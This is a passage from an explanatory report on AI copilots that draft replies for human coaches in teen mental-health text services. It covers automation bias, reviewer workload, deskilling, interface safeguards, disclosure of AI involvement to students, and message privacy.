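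Some types of error are also rarer than others. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from people writing on their behalf. The drafts disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. But when someone had written on a patient's behalf, the model identified the writer only 76% of the time. A person reviewing such drafts would get plenty of practice at spotting replies addressed to the wrong person but almost none at spotting confidential disclosures, even though a disclosure could do a teenager more harm.

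### Six seconds a message

The time available for each reply depends on how many chats are open and how often each student writes:

time per message = time between messages in one chat ÷ number of open chats

If a coach has 20 open chats and each student sends a message every two minutes, she has 120 ÷ 20 = 6 seconds for each message. In that time she has to read it, recall who the student is, read the draft reply and decide whether to send it. An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs 9.5 seconds just to read the 38-word draft to Josie from earlier, so at this pace the coach is approving drafts like that one before she has finished reading them.

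That is a bad moment and probably not typical of a shift. With Sonar's average of 15 active chats and one message every ten minutes in each, the coach would have 40 seconds per message.

If a coach spends 40 seconds checking each reply when 20 students are writing, a student will wait about 13 minutes for an answer. A service that promises fast replies pushes its coaches towards shorter checks, which produce excellent response times in its logs.

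Research supports a link between workload and automation bias, but not firmly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their minds are busy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. But a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent. The clearest form of the bias occurred at a rate of about 7%, so there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. People under time pressure did seem to move closer to the AI's wrong answers, which could make their errors more serious.

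Heavy workloads might also affect the drafts. Counsellors on the Indian crisis line told Pham and colleagues about occasional technical problems, including less accurate content when they handled several cases at once. If a busy evening raised the share of seriously wrong drafts from 2% to 3% and the share of errors missed from 40% to 60%, bad replies would rise from 8 to 18 per 1,000. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of such tools have used written cases or structured tasks. Nobody else is waiting for a reply in these studies, so most trials would not capture the effect of a heavy workload.

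### The case for keeping the copilot

None of this shows that students would be safer if coaches worked alone. A coach without a copilot can also forget to ask about the pills at the end of a long evening. In the hypothetical service above, eight bad replies per 1,000 would be an improvement if the same coaches wrote 15 without the copilot, but a serious problem if they wrote only three.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors answered 70.8% of the questions correctly without help and 82.6% after seeing the AI's answer and sources. With the AI, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Taking the AI away would have prevented the 23 new errors but brought back the 110 old ones, so judging it by the new errors alone would make it look dangerous when it helped overall.

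Counsellors describe similar benefits. One whom Pham and colleagues interviewed noticed a client's relationship with her mother only after the copilot raised it, and called the tool "a nice protective shield". Even an imperfect second reading of every message is useful to someone with a dozen conversations open.

Responders don't simply approve every draft. On the Indian line, 13 of the 20 interviewees routinely edited drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts they were offered. But ignoring a useless draft takes less skill than finding the one dangerous sentence in an otherwise good draft, and usage figures don't measure how often responders find such sentences.

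In the Pakistani trial, doctors trained on AI were still susceptible to its errors, but showing them how accurate the AI is likely to be may help. In a follow-up with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, such cues raised scores by 7.6 percentage points.

### When two are better than one

One test of a person working with an AI is whether the pair does better than the person alone, which is what a school cares about if the alternative is an unaided coach. A harder test is whether the pair also does better than the AI alone. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, for the finding that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They also note that other research has found pairs that did better than both.

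In the dermatology study, doctors using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors using it reached 82.6%, so they would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that a share *a* of drafts are good, that the reviewer repairs a share *c* of the bad ones and that she spoils a share *s* of the good ones. The share of good replies is then

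a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Review increases the share of good replies only if the reviewer repairs more bad drafts than she spoils good ones. If *a* is the share of drafts that are good, *c* the share of bad drafts she repairs, and *s* the share of good drafts she spoils, then (1 − *a*) × *c* must be greater than *a* × *s*. She therefore has to be more careful as the drafts get better. If she repairs 60% of the bad drafts, she must spoil fewer than one good draft in 15 when 90% of drafts are good, and fewer than about one in 80 when 98% are good.

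Later trials with doctors have mostly found the same thing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically outperform the model. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

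These trials don't show that student services should let the AI answer by itself, because they scored diagnoses and treatment decisions in written cases with complete information. A coach also has to find out what the student hasn't said, and she can phone a guardian or bring in a clinician when something feels wrong. The trials do undermine the assumption that a person and an AI working together must do better than either alone. That depends on whether each catches the other's mistakes, and nobody seems to have measured this for coaches.

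### What a student service would have to measure

Someone would first need to measure how often the drafts are seriously wrong. Clinicians could read a random sample alongside the conversations, looking for questions the draft should have asked as well as harmful sentences. Each draft should probably have at least two readers who don't see each other's ratings, because reasonable clinicians will disagree about some replies. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect where there are no clear benchmarks for a correct answer, as in a conversation with a lonely teenager.

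The service would then have to measure how many bad drafts its responders catch. It can do this with a seeded-error test, which shows responders drafts known to be faulty while ensuring that none can reach a student. Keeping errors realistically rare is difficult because the test then requires many drafts. To estimate the share caught to within ten percentage points either way, a service would need about 96 faulty drafts. Responders would have to review 480 drafts in total if one in five were faulty, and 9,600 if one in 100 were. Researchers therefore have a good reason to make errors common in their experiments, but as a result the experiments provide little evidence about attention during routine work.

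The caseload in the test matters just as much. A coach who checks drafts one at a time in a quiet room may catch nearly all the errors she would miss with 20 chats open. Results should also be reported separately for licensed clinicians, school counsellors, coaches and volunteers, since the radiologists' results suggest that experience can make a large difference.

Most of this research doesn't compare responders using a copilot with the same responders working without one. A randomised trial could do this if clinicians rated the replies without knowing which ones coaches had written unaided. Because serious errors are rare, each group would need about 3,600 replies to distinguish eight bad replies per 1,000 from 15 by the usual statistical standards, and more in practice because one coach's replies tend to resemble each other. Sonar could probably collect that many. The trial should also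 compare the ratings with what happened to the students, because a student may read no further replies after one that looks fine to a clinician.

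## Interface design, workload limits and training

A trial that compares replies written with and without the copilot would show how it affects students now, but not how it affects coaches after two years of use. Some coaches may become worse at writing replies or noticing warning signs by themselves, which is known as deskilling. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people can safely lose some mental arithmetic because calculators are so reliable, but that language models aren't yet reliable enough for this. Deskilling would also weaken the check on drafts, because coaches need the same skill to write replies and to check them. A coach who no longer knows how she would have answered Josie is less likely to notice that the draft about chemistry has no question about Friday.

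### Whether routine use erodes skill

Pham and colleagues surveyed 56 counsellors on the Indian crisis line. Of these, 69.6% agreed that the copilot had improved their skills, and 7.1% disagreed. Yet 11 of the 20 interviewees worried about losing skills or never developing them. One feared being unprepared for a move from texting to phone calls. Another, who didn't use the copilot, thought that using AI prevents real learning.

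These answers conflict less than they seem to. The survey went only to counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, while the interviews included people who had barely used it. A counsellor can also believe she has improved so far and still worry about the next few years.

Neither answer shows what counsellors can do unaided. If a counsellor's messages have improved since March, the copilot helped write them, so she can't easily tell how much of the improvement she would keep without it. Newcomers gave the copilot the most credit for their skills, but newcomers tend to improve quickly in any job. To find out, someone would have to take the copilot away and compare a counsellor's replies with those she wrote before she had it.

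Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Because the AI ran only on some days, they could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

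If the AI caused this fall, a few months were enough to weaken a skill that most of the doctors had practised for decades. But the study was observational, so something else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused it. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

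*Augmentation or erosion?* identified no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% at the end. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from start to end.

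The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the inexperienced doctors, the results are compatible with odds of finding a polyp from 21% lower to 34% higher than at the start, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about another colonoscopy study, interprets that study's results as a sign of learning.

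Coaches may be at greater risk than these doctors, because a coach who sends the AI's drafts stops doing much of the writing, while a doctor using AI still steers the instrument and inspects the whole bowel. But the coach might also learn from reading hundreds of competent replies.

### Learning from the copilot

The trial of the maths copilot gives some support to the more hopeful view. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly gave the tool to some of 783 tutors, who taught more than 1,000 students. Among students of lower-rated tutors, 65% passed the end-of-lesson test when their tutor had the tool, compared with 56% when their tutor did not. For less experienced tutors, the figures were 68% and 61%. These gains brought the weaker tutors' students level with those of stronger tutors who didn't have the tool. Tutors with access asked students to explain their reasoning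 about 10% more often and gave less generic praise, such as "Good job". The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

This is encouraging for services that employ coaches with limited training, but the tutors had the tool available while they taught. A tutor who presses a button and picks one of three suggested replies may learn why that reply is good, or may learn only how to use the tool. To find out which, the researchers would need to compare the tutors' lessons after taking the tool away.

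The published results suggest that the tutors stayed in practice at teaching without the tool. Having access to it raised the pass rate by four percentage points, and the researchers estimate that using it in a lesson raised the rate by 14 points. If so, tutors used it in slightly under a third of lessons.

The trial found no significant change in whether students thought their tutor cared about them. This result would matter more in a mental-health service than in a maths lesson, but students changed tutors too often for the surveys to be a good test.

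### Practice with simulated clients

A service can also use AI to train coaches before or between shifts. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, 94 novice counsellors in the United States and Britain texted with clients played by a language model. Everyone had a ten-minute chat, then 20 minutes of practice, then another ten-minute chat with a different simulated client. During the practice, a randomly chosen half could also read AI feedback on each of their replies. The feedback explained what was good or bad and suggested an alternative.

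Novices who practiced with simulated clients and received feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the client had said, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations. Those who practiced without feedback did not improve at these skills, and their empathy fell by about half a standard deviation. By the last chat, the two groups differed in empathy by 0.72 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the novices gave less advice because the simulated clients resisted it, and stopped trying to be warm because the clients reacted to warm and cold replies in much the same way.

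This study comes closer to measuring unaided skill than the tutoring trial does, because the novices wrote their own replies and got feedback only afterwards. It is still weak evidence about long-term skill, because the last chat took place on the same day and the client was again simulated. The feedback software and the scoring software were also trained on the same expert annotations, so the novices may have learned partly how to get high scores. The study had no group that trained without AI, and its scenarios left out suicidal thoughts, which coaches most need to handle well.

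Even so, an hour of such practice a month would be a small commitment for a service like Sonar, and it would not slow live conversations. The main condition is that coaches get feedback they can trust, because the group that practised without it became less empathic.

### Thinking before the draft appears

Training has a limited effect on automation bias. The Pakistani doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still followed the AI's errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical research in which steps taken at the moment of a decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they make a person think before accepting advice.

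Each of these safeguards uses up some of the time the copilot is meant to save. If a coach needs 90 seconds to read and answer a message by herself and 40 seconds with a draft, the copilot saves her 50 seconds per reply before the safeguards are added.

The simplest forcing step would require a coach to type a few words about what the student needs before she can see the draft. For Josie, she might write "what happens friday?" She could then compare the draft with her own idea. If the software also added her note to the prompt, the draft might ask about Friday. If the note took ten seconds to write, it would use up a fifth of the time saved.

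Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

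When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had a forcing step and 49% for people without any AI. The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. They made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions, which suggests that people also rejected more of the good advice. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from bad advice.

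The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another. This is encouraging for services whose coaches must click to see a draft, as counsellors do on the Indian crisis line, because a click takes almost no time. But the participants were not handling other conversations at the same time, whereas those counsellors often ask for a draft when they are overloaded.

Later research has been less favourable to forcing steps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might be violent. That task is much closer to a coach's risk judgement than choosing a side dish is. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse. Giving their own answer first also did not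 fully protect the dermatology doctors from the AI's wrong advice.

Volunteers who used HAILEY also wrote before seeing a suggestion, but that experiment measured empathy, not how many errors they caught. Coaches in a hurry might type a single letter to open the draft, so a service that requires a note first should read at least some of the notes.

### Hints and flags instead of full replies

A copilot can offer only part of a reply and leave the rest to the coach. For example, it could point out that Josie mentioned Friday and suggest asking about it, without drafting the message. The coach would then write the message herself, which would keep her in practice and make her less likely to send a pleasant but empty reply.

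The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment with fictional calls to a crisis hotline. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and members of the public read eight summaries of calls about men in a mental-health emergency, with the men's race and religion randomly varied. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a risk, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

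The same biased software therefore did less damage when it described the situation than when it recommended a response. Student services could easily apply this to escalation by displaying "possible mention of self-harm" instead of "call guardian". It is less clear whether this also works for ordinary replies, and the Dutch helpline trial, which offered examples instead of drafts, didn't settle the question.

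Showing part of an AI's answer isn't always safer than showing all of it. In *AI Watchdog*, people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the whole solution did better still. This may not apply to a full reply to Josie, because it doesn't show how the model arrived at it, whereas people can check each step of a full puzzle solution.

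Hints are expensive in time. If a coach needs 65 seconds to write a reply from a hint, half of the saving is gone.

### No drafts in dangerous conversations

Pham and colleagues suggest restricting the copilot to certain phases of a conversation or limiting how often counsellors can use it in each one, but they did not test either limit. A service could, for example, hide the draft whenever the risk software flags a message, so that the coach has to concentrate on the student.

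Counsellors on the Indian line disagreed about the copilot's value in such cases, so their opinions don't clearly support this. One with more than three years' experience said the copilot could suggest additional safety checks. It would make sense to keep those checks on the screen and remove only the draft.

The time lost depends on how long drafts stay hidden. In the invented example of 10,000 messages, the software raised about 543 alerts at the middle threshold. Hiding the drafts for only those messages would use up about 5% of the time the copilot saves. But a dangerous conversation doesn't end after one message. If the software also hid the next ten drafts after each alert, and the alerts were far enough apart that these didn't overlap, the loss would rise to about 60%. With the same rule, the high threshold would produce about 135 alerts and reduce the loss to 15%, but the copilot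 would keep drafting replies to 15 high-risk messages that the software hadn't flagged, compared with five at the middle threshold.

Those unflagged messages are the main weakness of the idea. Once coaches know that drafts disappear when the system flags danger, they will take a draft on the screen as a sign that all is well. Dani's message about his room would come with a cheerful draft, which the coach would have one more reason to trust.

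If a service withholds AI drafts in a crisis, coaches who rely on drafts all week would have to write by themselves only when a poor reply could do the most harm. By then they may have lost some of their skill at writing without drafts, so the service has to give them regular practice.

### Sources and uncertainty

CAIA's links to a client's own words are meant to help counsellors check the AI. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in total. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Explanations can also make people accept wrong advice more often.

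By this standard, a source link should help a coach catch an invented sister in Dani's summary, because she can check the source with one click. It would not help her notice that the summary leaves out the sentence about his room, since omitted text has no link. If she opened one link for every reply and spent eight seconds on it, she would use up 16% of the time saved.

In the meals experiment, people who saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Showing confidence is harder with language models because they can't yet express their uncertainty reliably, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain. Even an accurate confidence score might reflect only that sympathy is a normal response to a failed test, and the coach would learn nothing from it about Friday.

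A plain statement of what information the model had, such as "based on the last ten messages, without the summary", might be more useful. A coach can read that in two seconds and know where to look for gaps. This is untried, though general warnings have shown some promise. Cues about the AI's likely accuracy raised doctors' scores in the follow-up to the Pakistani trial. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but its participants were classifying invented tissue samples for an invented disease.

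### Regular work without the copilot

Pilots and surgeons practise for equipment failure, and coaches could do the same by answering some messages without AI drafts. If they wrote one reply in ten this way, the service would lose 10% of the time the drafts save, but it would regularly get a sample of their unaided work.

The Polish colonoscopy study is a reason not to expect too much from having coaches write some replies without the AI. Doctors performed 648 (47%) of the 1,382 examinations analysed from after the AI's introduction without using it. If the AI did weaken their skills, working without it nearly half the time didn't prevent that. However, they presumably got little feedback on what they had missed in those examinations, and coaches who got no feedback on their unaided replies would be in a similar position.

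Unaided practice should therefore include feedback from a supervisor, or from software that supervisors have checked. Much of it can use simulated clients, so that real students don't get slower or weaker replies while the coach trains. Some live practice is still worthwhile, because real students are less predictable and the coach may have other chats open.

### How many chats a coach should have

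All of these safeguards depend on coaches having time for them. Counsellors on the Indian line said that the copilot let them take on more cases and manage simultaneous ones better, so a service may be tempted to use the saved time for more chats. If each student writes every ten minutes, a coach who needs 90 seconds per reply can keep up with six chats. At 40 seconds per reply, she can keep up with 15, but that leaves her no time for notes, links or reconsidering a reply.

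The table uses the same invented timings. The evidence column separates tests with counsellors or other supporters from tests in other settings.

| Safeguard | Average extra time per reply | Share of saved time used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noting a first thought | 10 seconds | 20% | Peer supporters, for empathy only; mixed results elsewhere for catching errors |
| Hints instead of drafts | 25 seconds | 50% | Crisis-line counsellors, for confidence only; flags helped in invented hotline calls |
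| No draft for a flagged message | 2.7 seconds | 5% | Counsellors' opinions |
| Opening one source per reply | 8 seconds | 16% | Counsellors used a system with links; tests of error-catching come from elsewhere |
| One reply in ten without the copilot | 5 seconds | 10% | Indirect, from colonoscopy |

If a service adopted everything except the hints, the coach would need about 63 seconds per reply. She could then keep up with nine chats, three more than without the copilot. If the service gave her 15 anyway, she would have only 40 seconds per reply and would probably skip the safeguards first.

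A cap on simultaneous chats prevents this, but little evidence supports any particular number. On the Indian line, one counsellor with more than three years' experience often handled up to three clients at once, while a newcomer focused on one at a time. Sonar's coaches average far more, at 15 active threads each, though crisis conversations are more intense and move faster. The experiments on time pressure gave mixed results and didn't test caps.

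Caps are also the most expensive safeguard. If each coach handled nine busy chats instead of 15, a service would need two-thirds more coaches on duty to cover the same number of chats, and schools would probably have to pay for them. The service could reduce the cost by counting toward the cap only chats in which the student is likely to write again soon. It should also lower the cap when a conversation becomes dangerous, because a student who may be suicidal needs the coach's attention even when she isn't typing.

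## What students are told and how their messages are kept private

Students can't see how many other chats their coach has open. In early 2025, a 17-year-old in Richmond, California, told Jargon that her school's counsellors were very busy, but that on Sonar's service, then called Sonny, she had "someone to talk to one-on-one who's only focused on me". Sonar's staff were watching many other chats at the same time. She also said she felt that someone cared when Sonny texted after a few days of silence to ask how her college applications were going. The idea to text her may have come from Sonar's AI, which prompted staff to check in with students.

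### What a reply from a person implies

A student who gets a text from a coach will probably assume that the coach read her message, wrote the reply and remembers their earlier conversations. Sonar says that a person approves every message, so she is right that someone is there, but she may be wrong about what the coach did and remembers. If Josie's coach sends the draft about chemistry unchanged, the sympathy, the question and the melting-face emoji all come from software. A coach on a later shift who asks how the move went may have just read about it in a summary.

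Sending an AI-drafted message doesn't have to be deceptive. A family doesn't feel cheated by the printed verse in a condolence card, because everybody knows the sender didn't write it. A coach may also send a draft because it is just what she would have written. But a student doesn't know that drafts exist unless somebody tells her, and kind words mean more when they seem to have taken a little effort. "That sounds so hard" means less to a lonely teenager if she learns that her coach sent it with one click.

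### How the description of Sonar changed

Press coverage in 2025 left it unclear whether Sonny was a bot, a person or a mixture of the two. Jargon called it "part human, part AI" and a "hybrid chatbot". HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet, described an AI companion that "engages directly with students". HIT Consultant used "Wellbeing Companions" for the human staff who oversaw the conversations. CNN's *High schools have rolled out an AI-powered support service* called Sonny an "AI-assisted support system" and quoted an expert who considered every user a guinea pig. In its own slides, Sonar promised chat with "a trained coach" and listed response recommendations among the AI's tasks. Sonar's description seems to be the most accurate of these.

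The name probably added to the confusion, because a student who texts "Sonny" twice will tend to imagine one friend, even if two coaches answered. Sonar's chief executive, Drew Barvir, told Jargon that he made clear to schools and students at introductory meetings that Sonny wasn't a therapist. Sonar's website stated that its staff were "not licensed mental health professionals", according to WORLD's *Phoning a “friend”*, a critical opinion piece. Both statements are useful, but neither explains who writes the messages.

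By mid-2026 the company had shifted its emphasis to the humans. Barvir told SecondMuse that many young people accepted some role for technology but wanted to know that a real person was there when a conversation turned serious. He said this led the company to describe itself as "human-led support, made scalable through AI". The name Sonny doesn't appear in that interview or on the page Akron Children's wrote for families, where the suggested first text is "Hi, Sonar".

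The hospital tells parents that the coaches are "real people, not chatbots" and that technology may help "behind the scenes with quality and safety". It doesn't mention that the software suggests replies, although Common Sense Media had reported this in May. A parent who read only the hospital's page would reasonably conclude that coaches write all their own messages.

The arrangement seems to have changed much less than the wording. In both years, AI suggested replies and people decided what to send. Some of the 2025 coverage overstated the AI's independence, and the hospital's page understates its involvement. In its 2026 guide for parents, Common Sense Media describes human coaches "who use AI as a support tool", which is fairer but doesn't explain what the tool does. Education Week explained that students text with Sonar's coaches and not a chatbot, but also warned that the coaches might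 rely too much on "its chatbot".

### Clients who asked whether they were talking to AI

People can suspect they are talking to AI even when they aren't. Shah and colleagues analysed 75,777 conversations held without AI assistance on the Indian crisis line between 31 May 2024 and 31 March 2025. A language model found the clients who asked whether they were talking to AI. It then labelled each client's attitude to AI, what might have prompted the question, how the counsellor responded and what the client did next. Five research assistants labelled 100 conversations as a check.

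Clients raised the question in 1,157 conversations, or 1.5%. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

Both figures probably understate suspicion, because the model had instructions to ignore vague questions such as "Are you real?" and could not detect clients who wondered but didn't ask. But the line opens many conversations with automated messages, and some clients may have been asking about those. Of the 446 clients who first raised the question in the opening quarter of a conversation, 274 did so without any clear prompt from the counsellor.

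The line also introduced its copilot in March 2025. Shah and colleagues don't explain how they kept copilot conversations out of the data, and they acknowledge that a few counsellors may have secretly used AI, against the line's rules. Still, the copilot can't easily explain the whole rise. If the share had stayed at 0.8% until March, about two-fifths of all the conversations would have had to take place in March for the average to reach 1.5%.

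Young people asked more often. The published counts imply that among clients whose age was known, about 4.2% of those under 18 and 4.1% of those aged 18 to 24 raised the question, compared with 2.2% of those aged 35 or over. These rates are all above 1.5%, presumably because clients are more likely to mention their age in longer conversations. Suicidal thoughts came up in about 28% of the conversations with suspicion, compared with 16% of all conversations, so the people asking weren't just testing the service.

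Of the 1,157 clients, 250 (just over a fifth) said they didn't want AI or wanted a human. One wrote, "Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai". Only two said they would prefer AI, and ten had mixed feelings. The other 895 expressed no clear preference, so they shouldn't be counted as content with either. The most common complaint, raised in 226 conversations, was that AI lacks empathy. Only 32 clients worried about privacy.

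Shah and colleagues link the suspicion to unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long delays. This part of the evidence is weak, because nearly half of the cases had no clear trigger and the human labellers often disagreed about the triggers. But repetition was also the most common complaint about the copilot's drafts, so a copilot could easily make a human coach seem less human. Counsellors who used the copilot told Pham and colleagues that perfect grammar and instant replies may reveal the use of AI, so coaches may arouse suspicion by replying too quickly as well as too slowly.

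Counsellors answered the question with reassurance in 975 cases. Of those clients, 534 then seemed less suspicious, 269 moved on, and 33 (3.4%) ended the conversation. In the other 182 cases, the counsellor returned to the client's problem without answering, and 57 clients (31.3%) ended the conversation.

That is a large difference, but counsellors weren't randomly assigned to reassure people. In 133 of the 182 cases, the model had also labelled the counsellor as failing to answer the client's questions. Those conversations may already have been going badly, or the model may have applied that label because the question about AI went unanswered. It still seems sensible to answer a frightened person who asks whether anyone is there.

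Honest reassurance is harder for a service with a copilot. A counsellor on this line could write "I assure you; this is not ai!" because she had apparently composed the message herself. Sonar's coaches can honestly say they are human, and Common Sense Media found that Sonar answered "Are you real?" accurately. But a coach who has just sent a copilot's draft unedited can't honestly say that no AI was involved. She could say, "I'm a real person. I sometimes use software that suggests wording, but I decide what to send." Shah and colleagues' results don't show whether that would reassure anyone.

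Many counsellors became uneasy about the copilot when clients asked whether they were AI. Of the 20 whom Pham and colleagues interviewed, 14 described using it less after being asked, and eight talked about responding by voice. In *How AI Disrupts the Teen Mental Health Field*, Christ (2026), an online peer specialist for teenagers, writes from experience that being human is no longer enough to prove that you are human. His app offers voice messages and video calls, which can show that a person is present but not who wrote the last text.

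### Whether disclosure protects trust or spoils a good reply

The strongest argument for telling students about the AI is that they should be able to consent to it, regardless of how they would rate the messages. A student who objects to AI-written sympathy can ask for something else only if she knows the AI is being used. It is unclear how many would object. The 250 clients in India rejected the idea of talking to AI, which is different from talking to a person who uses it. Barvir's account suggests that many young people would accept talking to a person who uses AI, but he runs the company, and his evidence comes from young people who helped build the product.

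Supporters of disclosure also argue that it protects trust, because students may feel betrayed if they find out later. Many people objected when the platform Koko used GPT-3 without recipients' informed consent. Their outcry is weaker evidence of how the recipients felt, since onlookers can be angry on behalf of people who would not have minded.

Opponents of disclosure worry that a good reply will comfort students less if they know AI helped write it. Shah and colleagues write that reviewers who don't know the source rate AI-assisted messages as more human and empathetic than messages written by people alone, but that people rate messages lower when they suspect AI, whether or not they are right. If so, a student who doubts that her coach wrote a message could be disappointed by words that might otherwise have helped her.

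The studies they cite aren't about counselling, however. For the lower ratings, they rely on a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher about apologies at work. They also cite a 2025 paper by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, who found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. A message can persuade without comforting, so this finding doesn't settle the question either. A closer test would be to give students the same supportive reply, randomly labelled as written by a coach, by AI, or by a coach with AI help, and compare how many in each group kept texting.

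Saying nothing about AI also has a drawback, because students may wonder about it anyway, and coaches then have to handle the question in the middle of a difficult conversation. Clients on the Indian line suspected AI more than three times as often in March 2025 as in the previous June, although the line says its counsellors weren't using it. Still, clients raised the question openly in only about 1.5% of conversations, whereas a label on every message would raise it in all of them.

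### Where to tell students

A service can disclose its use of AI in its terms of service, at sign-up or on each message. Putting the disclosure in the terms is easiest for the company but least useful to a young student who opens the app in distress.

Labels on individual messages are hard to get right. If Josie's coach changes only "chemistry" to "Friday" in the AI's draft, software wrote nearly all of the message, but the coach wrote the word that matters. Another coach may rely on the AI's summary but type every word herself. Labels could also encourage coaches to make pointless edits to avoid the label. Labeling a chatbot is simpler because the software writes everything. Alongside identifies Kiwi as a chatbot at the top of every chat.

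A short statement at sign-up seems the best compromise for a copilot. It could read, "A real person reads your texts and decides what to send. Software suggests some of the wording, summarises past chats and looks for signs of danger." This is honest and doesn't interrupt anyone in distress. Some students will forget it by the time they need help, so coaches should also have an accurate answer ready for students who ask.

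### Who can read the messages

Sonar told Common Sense Media that its licensed clinicians monitor conversations in real time and review transcripts. This is good for safety, but it means that people other than the coach on duty read what a student writes. The AI also processes the messages. Jargon reported that Sonar had built the AI on several large language models, so a school should ask whether any outside company receives the text and how long that company keeps it.

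Alongside removes identifying details before its staff review chats for quality. That protects most students reasonably well, but less well when a student's story is distinctive. Someone who knows Dani could recognise him from the mentions of his mother, his suicide attempt and his habit of cleaning his room, even without his name.

Barvir told Jargon that Sonar gives schools aggregated data on the kinds of concerns students raise, and that its staff don't disclose what students write except in cases of self-harm or violence. At Berryville High School in Arkansas, school staff brought in experts to teach students how to cope with stress after texts increased before exams. But only 175 students there had signed up, so if a monthly report listed one student worried about pregnancy, school staff might guess who she was. To reduce this risk, a service should combine or leave out very small numbers.

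Sonar typically kept data for 60 days after a student closed an account, according to Jargon, and students or their families could ask it to delete chats at any time. Allowing families to do this is usually generous, but it could be dangerous if a girl had written that her father hits her and he asked for the deletion. The service would need an exception for such cases, and should tell students in advance whether a parent can request deletion.

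A student can agree to let Sonar's AI monitor her social media posts, but friends who reply to those posts haven't agreed to this.

Privacy promises can be much less reliable in apps sold directly to the public. Common Sense Media found one app that told users their conversations were "private and confidential", while its privacy policy allowed the company to use data for marketing and share it with outside providers. When Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores, users received no notice about what would happen to their mood logs and crisis conversations. Schools' contracts should specify who is responsible for students' messages if the vendor closes or another company buys it.

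### Parental consent, privacy laws and limits for minors

Akron Children's doesn't require a parent's consent for eligible patients aged 13 and older, and parents can't monitor the messages. A clinician has to discuss Sonar with these patients before they get access. Not requiring parental consent makes sense for teenagers whose parents would refuse it, including some who most need a private conversation. Christ says some of the teenagers he supports live in unsupportive or unsafe homes. But a 13-year-old who agrees to text a coach hasn't necessarily agreed to AI-written replies, especially if the information she and her parents receive doesn't mention them. Sonar also accepts children from the age of eight, so schools and clinics need to decide separately how consent should work for those under 13.

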